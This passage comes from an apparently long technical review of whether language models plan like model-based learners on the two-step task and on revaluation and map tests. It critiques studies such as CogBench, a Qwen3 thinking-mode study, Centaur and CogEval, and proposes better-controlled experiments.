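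Writing could also strengthen the planet-name shortcut, for example if a model writes "planet X had treasure, so I will go to planet X". Researchers could check for this by counting how many written answers mention the odds or the place where the last ship landed, but the preprint reports no such count.

Some models didn't keep to the word limits, and some began to produce chaotic text and were hard to bring back under control. The preprint doesn't explain how the program handled answers it couldn't read. Leaving them out would bias the score if they came mostly from confusing rounds, such as those after a rare transition.

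### Percentage gains from a small baseline

A percentage gain depends on the baseline as much as on the improvement, and b3 can be close to zero or negative. Three invented models show the problem:

| Model | b3 without the prompt | b3 with the prompt | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.06 | +0.04 | +200% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +50% |
| C | −0.02 | 0.06 | +0.08 | −400% |

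Although Model A has the largest percentage gain, its score rose the least. With 100 sessions for each prompt, the standard error of a difference is about 0.07, so Model A's improvement could easily be noise. Model C's percentage change is negative even though its score improved. The average gain for A and B also depends on how it is calculated. The mean of their percentage gains is 125%, but their mean score rises by only 57%, from 0.21 to 0.33.

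Coda-Forno and colleagues don't print the baseline scores behind their percentages, and they give no margin of error in the text for either average. The meaning of the percentages is also unclear. Their chart shows differences from the baseline, so 118.59% may mean that the average score more than doubled, or that it rose by 1.19 on the human-normalised scale, which would be more than the gap between a random player and the average person.

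The researchers combined the five models' results using inverse-variance weighting, which weights each result by one divided by its squared standard error. This makes the average more precise, but it gives more weight to models whose behaviour hardly varies. After 100 sessions, a model that repeats its last choice 98% of the time in every situation has a standard error of about 0.014, while one that repeats it half the time has a standard error of about 0.05. The first model would get about 13 times the weight of the second, although it barely responds to the game. Separate raw scores for all five models would show whether most improved or one dominated the average.

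### Thinking mode in Qwen3

In a June 2026 study, Javadov and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model can answer directly or write a long chain of reasoning first, using the same weights, and the researchers tested both modes.

They also built NeuReasoner, a structured prompting loop for the models with thinking switched off. At each step, the model picks one of four prompts named after brain networks, such as one for logic and one for imagining how events unfold. It pairs this with a prompt for one of six reasoning moves, such as proposing or checking an answer. Two separate calls to the same model run the two prompts without seeing each other's output. The model then reads both results and either picks another pair or commits to a choice. In the two-step task, one choice took an average of 20 calls with the 8B model, 34 with the 14B model and 33 with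 the 32B model.

For the 8B and 32B models, the researchers added two simpler methods with as many calls per choice as the loop. In the majority vote, the model answers the same question many times and the most frequent answer wins. In repeated revision, the model sees its previous answer and reconsiders it, over and over. The human-normalised model-basedness scores were:

| Method | 8B | 14B | 32B |
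|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.84 | 2.20 | 3.05 |
| Thinking mode | 5.38 | 6.13 | 6.77 |
| Prompting loop | 4.41 | 5.53 | 3.56 |
| Majority vote | −0.08 | not reported | 2.23 |
| Repeated revision | 0.28 | not reported | 0.80 |

Thinking mode raised the score at every size, by 3.7 to 4.5 times the human average. Model size can't explain the gain, since each model is compared with itself. But Qwen3 acquired its thinking mode in post-training, so the gain may reflect a trained way of reasoning as well as the extra writing.

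The loop raised the score about as much as thinking mode in the two smaller models and hardly at all in the largest. It isn't clear which of the loop's prompts helped. Javadov and colleagues removed the prompts one at a time in other tasks, but left out the two-step task because they considered its normalised rewards inflated. The prompt for imagining events made up 52% of the steps in the 14B model, 10% in the 8B model and 1% in the 32B model, and the models' scores in the loop followed the same order. With three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

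The highest scores are somewhat suspect. If the regression was linear with 0/1 coding, b3 can't exceed 2, so a human-normalised score of 6.77 implies that the human average was below 0.30. If the average was just under 0.30, the 32B model in thinking mode would have a b3 close to the maximum, where the name rule is a more likely explanation than planning. If the average was 0.15, the model's b3 would be about 1, which a very consistent planner could reach. We can't tell which explanation is right from the human-normalised scores alone, but the four stay probabilities would help.

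### How many rounds produced the scores

Javadov and colleagues describe their two-step data inconsistently. In their list of experiments, they report a single session of about 25 rounds per condition, the figure used above to judge the gap between the 8B and 32B models. But in an appendix table caption, they report pooling 25 episodes.

Their published rewards fit the second description better. Of the 13 human-normalised rewards for this task, nine differ from one another by multiples of about 0.074, as they would if 0.074 were worth one treasure. The lowest and highest of the nine would then be 46 treasures apart, but two sessions of 25 rounds can't differ by more than 25. With 25 sessions of the usual 20 rounds, there are 500 rounds in total, so one treasure changes the score by 0.2 percentage points. If that equals 0.074 on the human-normalised scale, people beat random play by about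 2.7 percentage points, which is plausible for this game. The other four rewards don't fit the pattern exactly, perhaps because the program dropped some unreadable answers.

The number of rounds per condition determines whether the gains from thinking mode are convincing. With 500 rounds, the standard error of a difference in b3 is at most about 0.14. Even if people averaged only 0.1, the gains would be about 0.4, nearly three times that error. With 25 rounds, the standard error could be as high as 0.63, and no single gain would be convincing. The pooled reading of 500 rounds is more likely, so the gain from thinking mode is probably real, but the researchers should confirm how many rounds they ran.

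### Majority votes and repeated revision

Reward gives a different ranking from model-basedness. These are the normalised rewards from the same games:

| Method | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.004 | 0.665 | −0.004 |
| Thinking mode | 0.665 | 1.186 | 1.260 |
| Prompting loop | 0.442 | 0.997 | 2.668 |
| Majority vote | 0.978 | not reported | 0.963 |
| Repeated revision | 1.247 | not reported | −2.160 |

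The 32B model earned more than twice as much reward on this scale with the loop as with thinking mode, but its model-basedness was about half as high. With majority voting, the 8B model matched the human reward, but its model-basedness fell slightly below that of a random player.

Javadov and colleagues argue that this last result occurs because voting erases the dependence between rounds that planning needs. The procedure they describe makes that unlikely, because each vote decides a single choice and every answer in it should draw on the same history. The winning choice and its result then enter the history for the next round, just as they do without voting.

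Voting does change choices in another way, by turning a weak preference into a strong one. Suppose a model makes the planner's choice 60% of the time in each of the four situations, which gives a b3 of 0.4. A vote among 20 independent answers, with ties broken at random, picks that choice about 81% of the time, and b3 rises to about 1.25. Suppose instead that the model also tends to repeat its previous choice, and stays 90% of the time where a planner would stay and 70% where a planner would switch. Its b3 is again 0.4, but after voting it stays almost every time in all four situations, so b3 falls to about 0.07 and hides most of the model's preference for planning.

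Voting should make little difference here, because a direct answer at temperature 0 is already the model's most probable one, and a vote among many short answers will usually pick the same one. The 8B model's drop from 0.84 to −0.08 is at most 0.27 in raw b3 if the regression was linear. That is slightly less than two standard errors with 500 rounds, and well within the noise with 25. A score of −0.08 is also indistinguishable from zero. The 32B model still scored 2.23 with voting, which is hard to explain if voting destroys what planning needs.

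The evidence that reward matched people's is no stronger. If the game had 500 rounds, a normalised reward of 0.978 means about 13 more treasures than the direct answers earned, and two players choosing at random would typically differ by about 16. The two differences behind the finding that voting preserved reward but removed planning may therefore both be due to chance. Even a reliable difference in reward would not show how a model chose, because planning barely increases reward in this game.

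With repeated revision, the 32B model had a reward of −2.160, about 29 fewer treasures than a random player would expect in 500 rounds. This shortfall is harder to attribute to chance. Repeated requests to reconsider may lead the model to abandon good answers, especially if it has no room to work out why they were good.

Javadov and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that the loop's structure matters, not only the extra computation, but they matched the number of calls rather than the number of tokens. Averaged over all CogBench tasks, the 8B model wrote about 3,900 tokens per choice in the loop and one token when it answered directly. A vote among 20 direct answers would total only a few dozen tokens. Thinking mode is a better comparison because it also uses thousands of tokens but lacks the loop's structure, and it scored higher on model-basedness at all three sizes. This suggests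 that room to reason matters more than the sequence of prompts, at least in models that have learned to use it.

### What shifts the balance in people

People also plan more in some conditions than in others. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) list stress, time and the size of the stakes among the influences. They also list cognitive load, meaning the demands of other mental work done at the same time, and cite experiments including one by Otto and colleagues (2013). *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* treats the fact that load impairs planning as evidence that planning draws on limited mental resources. Its main claim is that practice can make planning automatic.

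Held and colleagues tested whether people learn to plan more in environments where planning is useful. They used the redesigned game with two pairs of spaceships, where knowing the routes matters mainly when the pair changes from one round to the next. For the first 125 rounds, the pair changed 80% of the time for one group of students and 20% of the time for the other. Neither group was told this. Both groups then played 125 test rounds in which the pair changed half the time.

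In the test rounds, the mean mixing weight w was 0.79 in the group that had seen frequent changes and 0.67 in the other group. Among the 140 participants, this difference was moderate (t = 2.37, one-sided p < 0.01). The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the researchers also predicted that the groups would differ in how rewards affected the next choice, and they didn't find that difference. The effect therefore appears in the fitted model but not in the simpler analysis of choices.

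Neither Coda-Forno and colleagues nor Javadov and colleagues tried an equivalent of load or practice on language models. Da Pelo and colleagues came somewhat closer to practice by giving models information about the game's rewards, drawn from 150 simulations. But they measured how well the models predicted human choices, so the result doesn't show whether the information made the models' own play more model-based.

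An equivalent of cognitive load would have to take away something a language model needs. A list of digits to remember wouldn't do this, because the digits stay in the prompt. A limit on reasoning tokens would come closer. So would a second task that uses up part of a fixed token limit, such as updating a running total of all the treasures each round.

Practice is easier to copy. A researcher could let a model play 125 rounds in which the pair of spaceships changes often, keep those rounds in the prompt, and then run the test rounds. The model should make the early choices itself. If a program made them, the model might continue the pattern in the text, and the researcher could mistake imitation of a planner for a learned preference for planning.

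### A before-and-after test

A good test would change only one thing at a time and use the same games for every condition. Before the first session, the program draws the starting reward odds, their drift and the ships' random outcomes for every round, and saves the random seed that reproduces them. The model then plays the same sessions under each condition, so the same choice in the same round gets the same result.

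Pairing removes much of the variation that comes from lucky and unlucky games. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 200 sessions per condition, rather than the nearly 400 needed without pairing, are enough to detect a difference of 0.1 in b3. The benefit shrinks once the model chooses differently in the two conditions, because the histories then diverge. It also helps to save a few hundred histories from the direct-answer games and ask the model for its next choice under each method, so that the methods are compared on identical histories.

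The methods also need the same limit on output tokens, and the researcher should report how many tokens each one actually used. With a limit of 300 tokens per choice, the conditions could be:

| Condition | What the model writes before it chooses | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | nothing | baseline |
| Filler | a copy of recent lines from the history | tests whether extra tokens help without reasoning |
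| Free reasoning | whatever it considers useful | tests whether reasoning helps |
| Step back | principles, then reasoning | tests whether the instruction adds anything |
| Majority vote | three answers with 100 tokens of reasoning each | tests several short attempts against one long one |

Thinking mode needs a higher token limit because Qwen3 typically writes thousands of tokens. Running it with limits of 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens would show whether the score rises steadily with thinking time or levels off early. Comparing these scores with those from free reasoning at the same limits would show how much of the gain depends on the trained mode.

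The researcher should run the direct-answer condition twice with the same seeds. Answers can vary even at temperature 0, so the gap between the two runs shows how much scores can differ when nothing has changed. The researcher should also decide in advance how to handle unreadable answers, such as by replacing each with a random choice and reporting how many there were.

The report should give the four stay probabilities and the raw b3 with its 95% interval for each condition, and the difference in b3 for each comparison, with an interval from resampling whole pairs of sessions. A statement such as "b3 rose from 0.20 to 0.45, a difference of 0.25 (0.15 to 0.35)" remains meaningful when the baseline is close to zero. A fitted choice model would help rule out greater consistency as an explanation for a change in b3, and neutral ship names would help rule out the planet-name shortcut.

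These tests are inexpensive. At the May 2026 prices that Javadov and colleagues list, 1,000 two-step choices by the 32B model cost about $1.12 in thinking mode and $14.10 in the loop. Two hundred sessions of 20 rounds require 8,000 choices, which would cost about $9 in thinking mode and $113 in the loop.

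## Testing whether training raises the score

Unlike prompts and thinking time, training changes a model's weights. Developers often train models by model-free reinforcement learning, but this doesn't necessarily make the models' choices model-free. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small network with a model-free algorithm on many versions of the two-step task, and its choices showed the model-based pattern.

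### How model-free training can produce model-based choices

The network was recurrent, so its internal activity carried over from one step to the next. At each step it received the place it was in, its last action and the reward that followed. The training algorithm made an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network had predicted. This algorithm is model-free because it never predicts where an action will lead.

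In this version of the game, action A led to place X 75% of the time and to place Y 25% of the time, and action B did the reverse. One place gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each game lasted ten rounds. The program picked the better place at random for each new game, but the probabilities of reaching each place never changed. After training, Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights and ran new games, in which its stay probabilities matched those of a model-based player. When they withheld the reward from its input, it played at chance level.

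The network could still learn with frozen weights because its activity recorded the game so far. Training had shaped how that activity led to choices. Language models do something similar when they learn in context.

The calculation in the table shows why training favoured the model-based pattern. It compares three rules for the second round of a game, when the player has seen only one outcome.

| Rule for the second round | Chance of reward |
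|---|---|
| Always choose A | 50% |
| Stay after a reward, switch after no reward | 58% |
| Choose the action that usually leads to the place that now looks better | 66% |

Suppose the network chose B, landed at X through a rare transition and got a reward. X is now 90% likely to be the better place. Switching to A is rewarded 66% of the time, and repeating B is rewarded 34% of the time. Early in training the network tries both, and the algorithm makes switching more likely in this situation only because it is rewarded more often. The algorithm also reinforces the more often rewarded choice in the other three situations, and together these changes produce the model-based pattern.

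The training games matter as much as the algorithm, because the same algorithm could also have produced a habit. If X had been the better place in every game, always choosing A would have earned a reward in 70% of rounds, and the network would not have learned to respond to single outcomes. It would have stayed with A whatever happened, giving a b3 of 0.

The network could have made these choices without planning. Because the routes were the same in every game, it could have stored fixed links such as "after a reward at X, choose A", like the cue player that Akam and colleagues simulated. Wang and colleagues suspect that their network worked this way. If each game had new routes, such links would be useless, and the network would have to learn the routes before it could use them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came closer to real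 planning.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. This network was trained on the same game it was tested on, while developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming. In another of the 2016 experiments, networks learned to play pairs of slot machines. Those trained on machines with linked odds did well on other linked pairs but worse than usual on unlinked ones. A strategy learned on one kind of task may therefore not help on another, and may even worsen performance.

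### When model-free training produces thinking

Reinforcement learning can make language models write out their reasoning more often before they answer, even though the reasoning itself earns no reward. Hanna and Corrado study this puzzle in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), using what they call a thought Markov decision process (thought MDP).

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task by its states, the available actions, the chances of moving between states, and the rewards. A thought MDP adds thought states and thought actions. At each step, the agent either acts on the world or takes a thought action, which changes only its thought state. For a language model, the thought state is the reasoning written so far, and a thought action adds to it. Every step, including a thought action, discounts later rewards by a factor γ, so thinking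 for longer makes those rewards worth less.

An optimal agent in this setting never thinks. It already knows the best action everywhere, so thinking would only delay the reward. An agent that is still learning may gain from thinking if it acts better in one thought state than in another. Policy iteration, the idealised form of learning that Hanna and Corrado analyse, selects a thought action when:

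γ × value after the thought > value of each action available now

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the best immediate action is worth 0.3. If the agent's situation is worth 0.6 after a thought, thinking is worth 0.54 and the agent learns to think. If it is worth only 0.32 after the thought, thinking is worth 0.288 and the agent acts at once. The agent therefore learns to think only if its starting policy already contains some better behaviour that a thought can bring out.

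A real learner also has to discover thinking by trial and error. For goal-reaching tasks, Hanna and Corrado show that thinking lowers a bound on how hard the task is to learn if the chance of starting to think, multiplied by the chance of success afterwards, exceeds the chance of success without thinking. For example, an agent that thinks in 10% of attempts and then succeeds half the time meets this condition if it would succeed 1% of the time without thinking.

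To test whether language models meet the requirement for a better thought state, the researchers asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Tulu 2, Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Mistral families. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy was between 0% and 7.2%. With intermediate steps in the prompt, it rose to between 28.5% and 96.1%.

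However, the researchers had written those steps themselves, with the correct partial sums, so the models only had to add the last number. The experiment shows that good reasoning in the prompt helps a model answer, but it didn't measure how often the models would write such reasoning unaided, which also affects whether training can reinforce it. Hanna and Corrado did not then train these models with reinforcement learning.

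In one experiment, a small network in a 5×5 grid first learned by imitation to walk to one of two opposite corners, depending on whether A or B had last appeared in its history. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. A network that could output the letters itself learned this task much faster than one that could not, and networks that skipped the imitation stage never learned it. The trained network output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second, so its "thoughts" triggered skills it already had.

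Thinking in this sense doesn't have to involve looking ahead. Reinforcement learning favours whatever text leads to more reward, and in the original two-step task a good planner earns no more reward than a good model-free player. Training on that task would therefore do little to encourage a language model to plan its first choice, even if it could. Training on Wang and colleagues' version would encourage planning, because planning earns more reward there.

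### Training on human choices

Centaur can be compared with the model it was trained from, although it was trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, good or bad, of about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They kept the original weights and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

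The researchers tested Centaur on two-step players they had left out of its training, and on the magic carpet version of the task, which was new to it. The table shows the average prediction error per choice. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, two-step task | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Magic carpet version | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

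An error of 0.50 means that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 61%, compared with about 54% for Llama. Centaur's advantage was just as large with the new story. The researchers took the hybrid model's settings from a spaceship experiment, so it was also being applied to a new story. But these averages include second-stage choices, where model-based and model-free players behave alike, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean a better account of planning.

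Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play the game itself, adding its own choices to the history. Some of these simulated players were purely model-free, some purely model-based, and others mixed. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the version published in 2025, describes their distribution as having two peaks, as it does in people. The published chart compares Centaur with people but leaves out Llama, so it doesn't show how much of this variety came from training.

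Centaur can produce all these players with one set of weights because it continues whatever session record it is given. Binz and colleagues argue that to predict a person's next choice, it must infer from the earlier choices what kind of person is playing. If so, its model-basedness varies from session to session, and a single average describes little of its behavior. Researchers testing a model trained on human data should therefore report how scores vary between sessions, and each session should be long enough to score on its own.

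### Why a more human-like score can be lower

Binz and colleagues ran CogBench on Llama before the training and on Centaur, the model the training produced. They plot the model-basedness scores but don't give the numbers, and they report that Centaur moved closer to people on all ten behavioural measures. As with human-feedback training, moving closer to people could mean a higher or a lower model-basedness score. For example, a model whose score fell from 3 to 1.2 would be closer to the human average of 1.

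CogBench also uses the spaceship story, which was in Centaur's training data, so this was not a test on an unfamiliar task. Temperature can also raise the score. The mixed player in the chapter on scoring has stay probabilities of 0.85, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.60. A model that had learned these probabilities and chose with them would have a b3 of 0.4. At temperature 0, CogBench's usual setting, the same model would always take the likelier option, so the probabilities would become 1, 1, 0 and 1, and b3 would rise to 1. If people average 0.4, the model would have a human-normalised score of 2.5 despite having learned the mixed player's probabilities exactly.

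In a real session the probabilities vary from round to round, so the distortion would be less regular. Even so, a model trained to imitate people should play at temperature 1, where it chooses each option as often as it predicts people would. The untrained model should play at the same temperature, or the comparison will mix the effect of training with the effect of temperature.

### The objection that imitation is not mechanism

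Da Pelo and colleagues accept that Centaur behaves like people in the two-step task, and their framework, LAPITHS, gives it the maximum score for reproducing the human mixture of model-based and model-free play. They object to inferring human mechanisms from this behaviour, a mistake they call the ascription fallacy. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so one would expect agreement whatever mechanism the model uses.

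They also score how closely a system's workings match those that theories of human learning assume. For the two-step task they use four criteria, and Centaur meets one of them:

| Criterion | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Updates itself after each outcome | 1/3 | no |
| Computes values from the transition odds | 1/3 | no |
| Keeps information from the first choice until the reward | 1/6 | yes |
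| Has a limited working memory | 1/6 | no |

The first criterion requires a system's weights to change during the game. This may be a fair requirement for a model of the human brain, but failing it doesn't show that a system can't learn or plan. Wang and colleagues' network would also fail because its weights were frozen, although it clearly learned from outcomes. The second verdict is only an inference from Centaur's architecture.

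Their experiment with five other language models has another weakness. The models could see which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, which no player knows before choosing. With this information, their errors were 0.54 to 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed it, the error rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, barely better than guessing. The close match is therefore poor evidence that other models can do what Centaur does, or that Centaur's training was unnecessary.

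The argument doesn't depend on that experiment. In the game Wang and colleagues used for their network, a planner and a player with a few fixed links could make the same choices. Even if a model predicted those choices perfectly, we couldn't tell from its predictions which of the two it was imitating or how its own network produced them.

The Centaur papers came out before this criticism and don't answer it directly. Their most relevant evidence is that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain activity better than Llama's did in scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that such a correlation doesn't establish a shared mechanism. They had language models write out brain-activity values, which correlated with human scans at up to 0.93. However, the prompt included an example of such values, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have partly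 reproduced its general pattern. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* leaves the question of how Centaur processes information to future research.

### The missing before-and-after test

None of these studies tested the same language model on the two-step task before and after reinforcement learning. CogBench used regression to examine the effect of human-feedback training, but the models it compared also differed in other ways. The Qwen3 study switched thinking mode on and off in models that were already trained.

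A direct test needs two saved copies of one model, from just before and just after the reinforcement-learning stage. Each copy should play with one-word answers and with room to reason, under the same prompt and token limit. These invented b3 scores show how the results could differ:

| Effect of training | One-word answers, before → after | With reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
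| Better use of written reasoning | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Higher score in both formats | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 0.6 |

In the second row, the gain from reasoning grows by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6. With 100 sessions in each of the four conditions, the standard error of that increase is about 0.10, so the increase would be clear. An increase of only 0.1 would be unclear even with 400 sessions per condition, because the standard error would still be about 0.05.

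A second experiment could test whether the training games determine the strategy, as the 2016 result suggests. A researcher would train two copies of a model with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. One copy would play games in which planning increases reward and the routes are new each time. The other would play games in which the chance of reward depends only on the first choice, not on where the player lands. Both would then play the original task with an unfamiliar story. If only the first copy's score rose, the difference would come from the games, since the algorithm was the same.

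Human data allow a similar comparison. One copy of a model could be trained on data from participants with a high mixing weight, and another on data from participants with a low one. Both copies might get better at predicting the participants they were trained on, while their own scores moved in opposite directions.

Some comparisons need no new training. Binz and colleagues tested versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for following instructions, reasoning and general use. None predicted human choices better than the original model. The same models could also play the two-step task themselves, and their scores would show whether these kinds of training change how a model makes its own choices.

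## Checking the result with other tasks and inside the network

A two-step score only describes a model's choices in one game. Revaluation tests help show whether the same model would plan on a different map, and studies of internal activity help show how its network arrived at its choices.

### A map with six rooms

In a revaluation test, an agent learns a map, and the researcher then changes a reward or a route. The agent's next choice shows whether it has taken the change into account. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) adapted such tests for language models from experiments in which people had watched images or videos.

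The simplest map has six rooms and a lobby with two doors. One door leads to room 1, then room 3, then room 5, where a chest holds $10. The other leads to room 2, then room 4, then room 6, where a chest holds $50. The best choice in the lobby is room 2.

In the reward test, the player lands directly in room 3, walks on to room 5 and finds $100 there. It then lands in room 4, walks on to room 6 and finds the usual $50. Back in the lobby, it should now choose room 1. In the route test, the chests keep their original contents, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Room 1 is the better choice here too, because it now leads to the $50.

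A model-free agent has stored a value of 10 for room 1 and 50 for room 2. The $100 raises its values for rooms 3 and 5, but the value of room 1 changes only when the agent next walks from room 1 to room 3, so the agent still chooses room 2 in both tests. A planner stores the links between rooms and traces them from the lobby each time it chooses, so it chooses correctly in both.

An agent with a successor representation gets only the reward test right. For each room, it stores how often it expects to visit every other room afterwards, and it keeps the rewards in a separate list. It then calculates:

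value of room = sum over all rooms of (expected visits × reward there)

In the full definition, later visits count for less, but on this map we can treat every forecast as 0 or 1. From room 1, the agent expects one visit to room 5 and none to room 6. When the chest in room 5 increases to $100, the agent immediately values room 1 at $100. But after the route change, the agent's forecast for room 1 still contains room 5, so it values room 1 at $10 and keeps choosing room 2 until it has walked the new route from the start.

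| Agent | What it stores | After the reward change | After the route change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | a value for each room | room 2 (wrong) | room 2 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | expected visits, and rewards | room 1 (right) | room 2 (wrong) |
| Planner | links between rooms, and rewards | room 1 (right) | room 1 (right) |

Both tests have the same right answer, and it was the wrong answer before the change. A language model that switches its answer whenever the text mentions a change would therefore pass both without using the map. A researcher can detect this by adding changes that shouldn't affect the choice, such as raising the amount in room 5's chest to only $30. The room numbers are also a clue, because one route originally has only odd numbers and the other only even ones. A model could connect the $100 in room 5 with room 1 by matching odd numbers, so random names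 are safer.

### What revaluation adds to the two-step score

In the two-step task the routes never change, so an agent with a successor representation can make exactly the same choices as a planner. Its forecasts are the 70/30 odds, so after the win at the blue planet in the earlier example, it would value the ships as the planner did and switch to B. Both agents can therefore produce a high b3, but researchers can distinguish them by changing the routes.

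For a language model, the difference is when it works out where each option leads. It could do this while reading the history, then combine those forecasts with the rewards when it has to choose. Or it could store each link separately and connect them only when it chooses. Old sentences also stay in the prompt after a change, so a wrong answer may mean only that the model relied on an outdated sentence.

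Revaluation tests need much less data than the two-step task because each question has a right answer. If a researcher asks 30 versions of a two-door question with fresh names, a model that is guessing will get 21 or more right only about 2% of the time. By comparison, a CogBench run needs 4,000 answers. However, each route in the six-room map always leads to the same place, so the map can't show whether a model weighs likely and unlikely outcomes correctly.

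### CogEval in 2023

In CogEval, a separate project from CogBench, Momennejad and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1 and Google's Bard, on six maps. Three were fairly simple: the six-room map, a seven-room tree, and a 12-room version of the six-room map with chance transitions. Each of the other three had dense clusters with a few links between them. The researchers also reworded the maps as ties between people or relations between objects.

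There were 15 kinds of task, covering ordinary route-finding, changed rewards, changed routes, shortcuts and detours. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times at each of three temperatures with OpenAI's models, and once with the others. These are some of the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step path | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
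| Two-step path | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Three-step path | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Best-paying path, before any change | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| After a reward change | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| After a route change | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

GPT-4 did almost equally well after a reward change and after a route change. An agent with a successor representation should do much better after a reward change than after a route change, and a planner should do well after both, so GPT-4's scores match neither. The scores are also hard to interpret because GPT-4 scored only 0.58 before anything had changed, and guessing scores 0.5 on a two-door question. If a model gets the original question wrong, its later answer can't show whether it adapts, so a better analysis would count only the cases in which the model had answered the original question correctly.

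The paper labels the spread around these averages, often about 0.4, as a standard error. But 0.4 is too large for the standard error of an average over many scores between 0 and 1, so it is probably the standard deviation. If so, the averages are more precise than they appear, but performance varied widely from task to task. In a regression, the map, the model and the kind of task all had large effects on success, while temperature had no detectable effect (p = 0.53).

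The typical errors were links that didn't exist, routes longer than necessary, and loops. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans contained a nonexistent link. On one clustered map, GPT-4 had to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away. It failed all 30 times at temperature 0, and its success rate never exceeded 10% at higher temperatures. Yet when asked, the models could usually list which rooms were connected.

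The models did worse on the seven-room tree than on the 12-room map, so size alone didn't explain the failures. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the simple maps were easier because the prompt described whole routes, and a model had to change only one step. For the clustered maps, the prompt gave single links and the model had to assemble the route. They concluded that the models of 2023 showed no ready-made ability to plan, perhaps because the models didn't understand the underlying maps. The study had no human scores on the same prompts, so it can't show how hard people would find them.

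This conclusion is compatible with CogBench, in which GPT-4 had a much higher model-basedness score than people, because the two studies tested different amounts of planning. A player of the two-step task has to look only one transition ahead before comparing the aliens, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect on one-step paths in CogEval.

A task that requires planning should therefore have several steps and more possible routes than the prompt spells out. How much a player must keep track of at each step also matters. In the two-step task, the planet's name is enough to describe the player's position, while a plan for loading several lorries depends on where every parcel and lorry is after each move. A language model that writes out its reasoning can easily record the planet, but it may lose track of the parcels, so success on the two-step task is weak evidence that it can solve problems like loading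 lorries.

### Does the 2023 verdict still hold?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that the earlier conclusion was too broad. They tested 11 models with public weights from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on 1,040 formal planning problems. Each model answered directly and, in most cases, also with thinking switched on or with files for keeping notes.

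The researchers asked whether one underlying ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. A statistical model with two abilities fitted better:

chance of a right answer = (chance of coping with the local steps) × (chance of coping with the wider search)

Because the formula multiplies the two chances, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance of handling the steps and a 10% chance of handling the search solves the problem 9.5% of the time. Raising the 95% to 99% increases that only to 9.9%.

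Models got better at handling local steps, such as predicting the result of an action or checking whether a given plan works, with larger size and with thinking. Their ability to handle the wider search, which means working out which situations can ever arise or which conditions every successful plan must meet at some point, stayed roughly the same. Qwen3.5 27B with thinking got 93.1% of plan checks and 76.2% of predictions about the result of an action right. Its accuracy was 56.9% on whether a condition could ever come about and 6.9% on which actions could ever become possible.

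Huang and colleagues also gave the model a verified list of all reachable situations, which raised its accuracy from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because it translated the problem incorrectly or left situations out. The model was therefore better at using a complete list than at producing one. This resembles the CogEval finding that models did better when the prompt laid out whole routes.

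Accuracy also depended on the answer format. On the question about which actions could ever become possible, models averaged about 3% accuracy when they had to produce an answer and 63% when they only had to accept or reject one. Guessing explains much of that difference, but providing options also removes the need to search for them. The two-step task always offers two ships, and the six-room test offers two doors, so both could overstate how well a model plans when it has to find its own options.

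Newer models can also handle larger maps than those in CogEval. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80–86% of mazes with 25 to 49 squares when it reasoned in writing and the prompt listed which squares were connected. The largest CogEval map that Momennejad and colleagues describe had 16 places. The maze study did not repeat CogEval, since it used a different task, and it also found marked inconsistencies in how models reasoned about space.

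Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) challenge the suggestion that language models don't understand the underlying maps in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They tested 11 models with public weights, from about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on prompts that stated two relationships among three people or things. For example, if Alice has a daughter Beth, and Beth has a daughter Carol, the model should infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. Models above about 10 billion parameters could generally make these inferences, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

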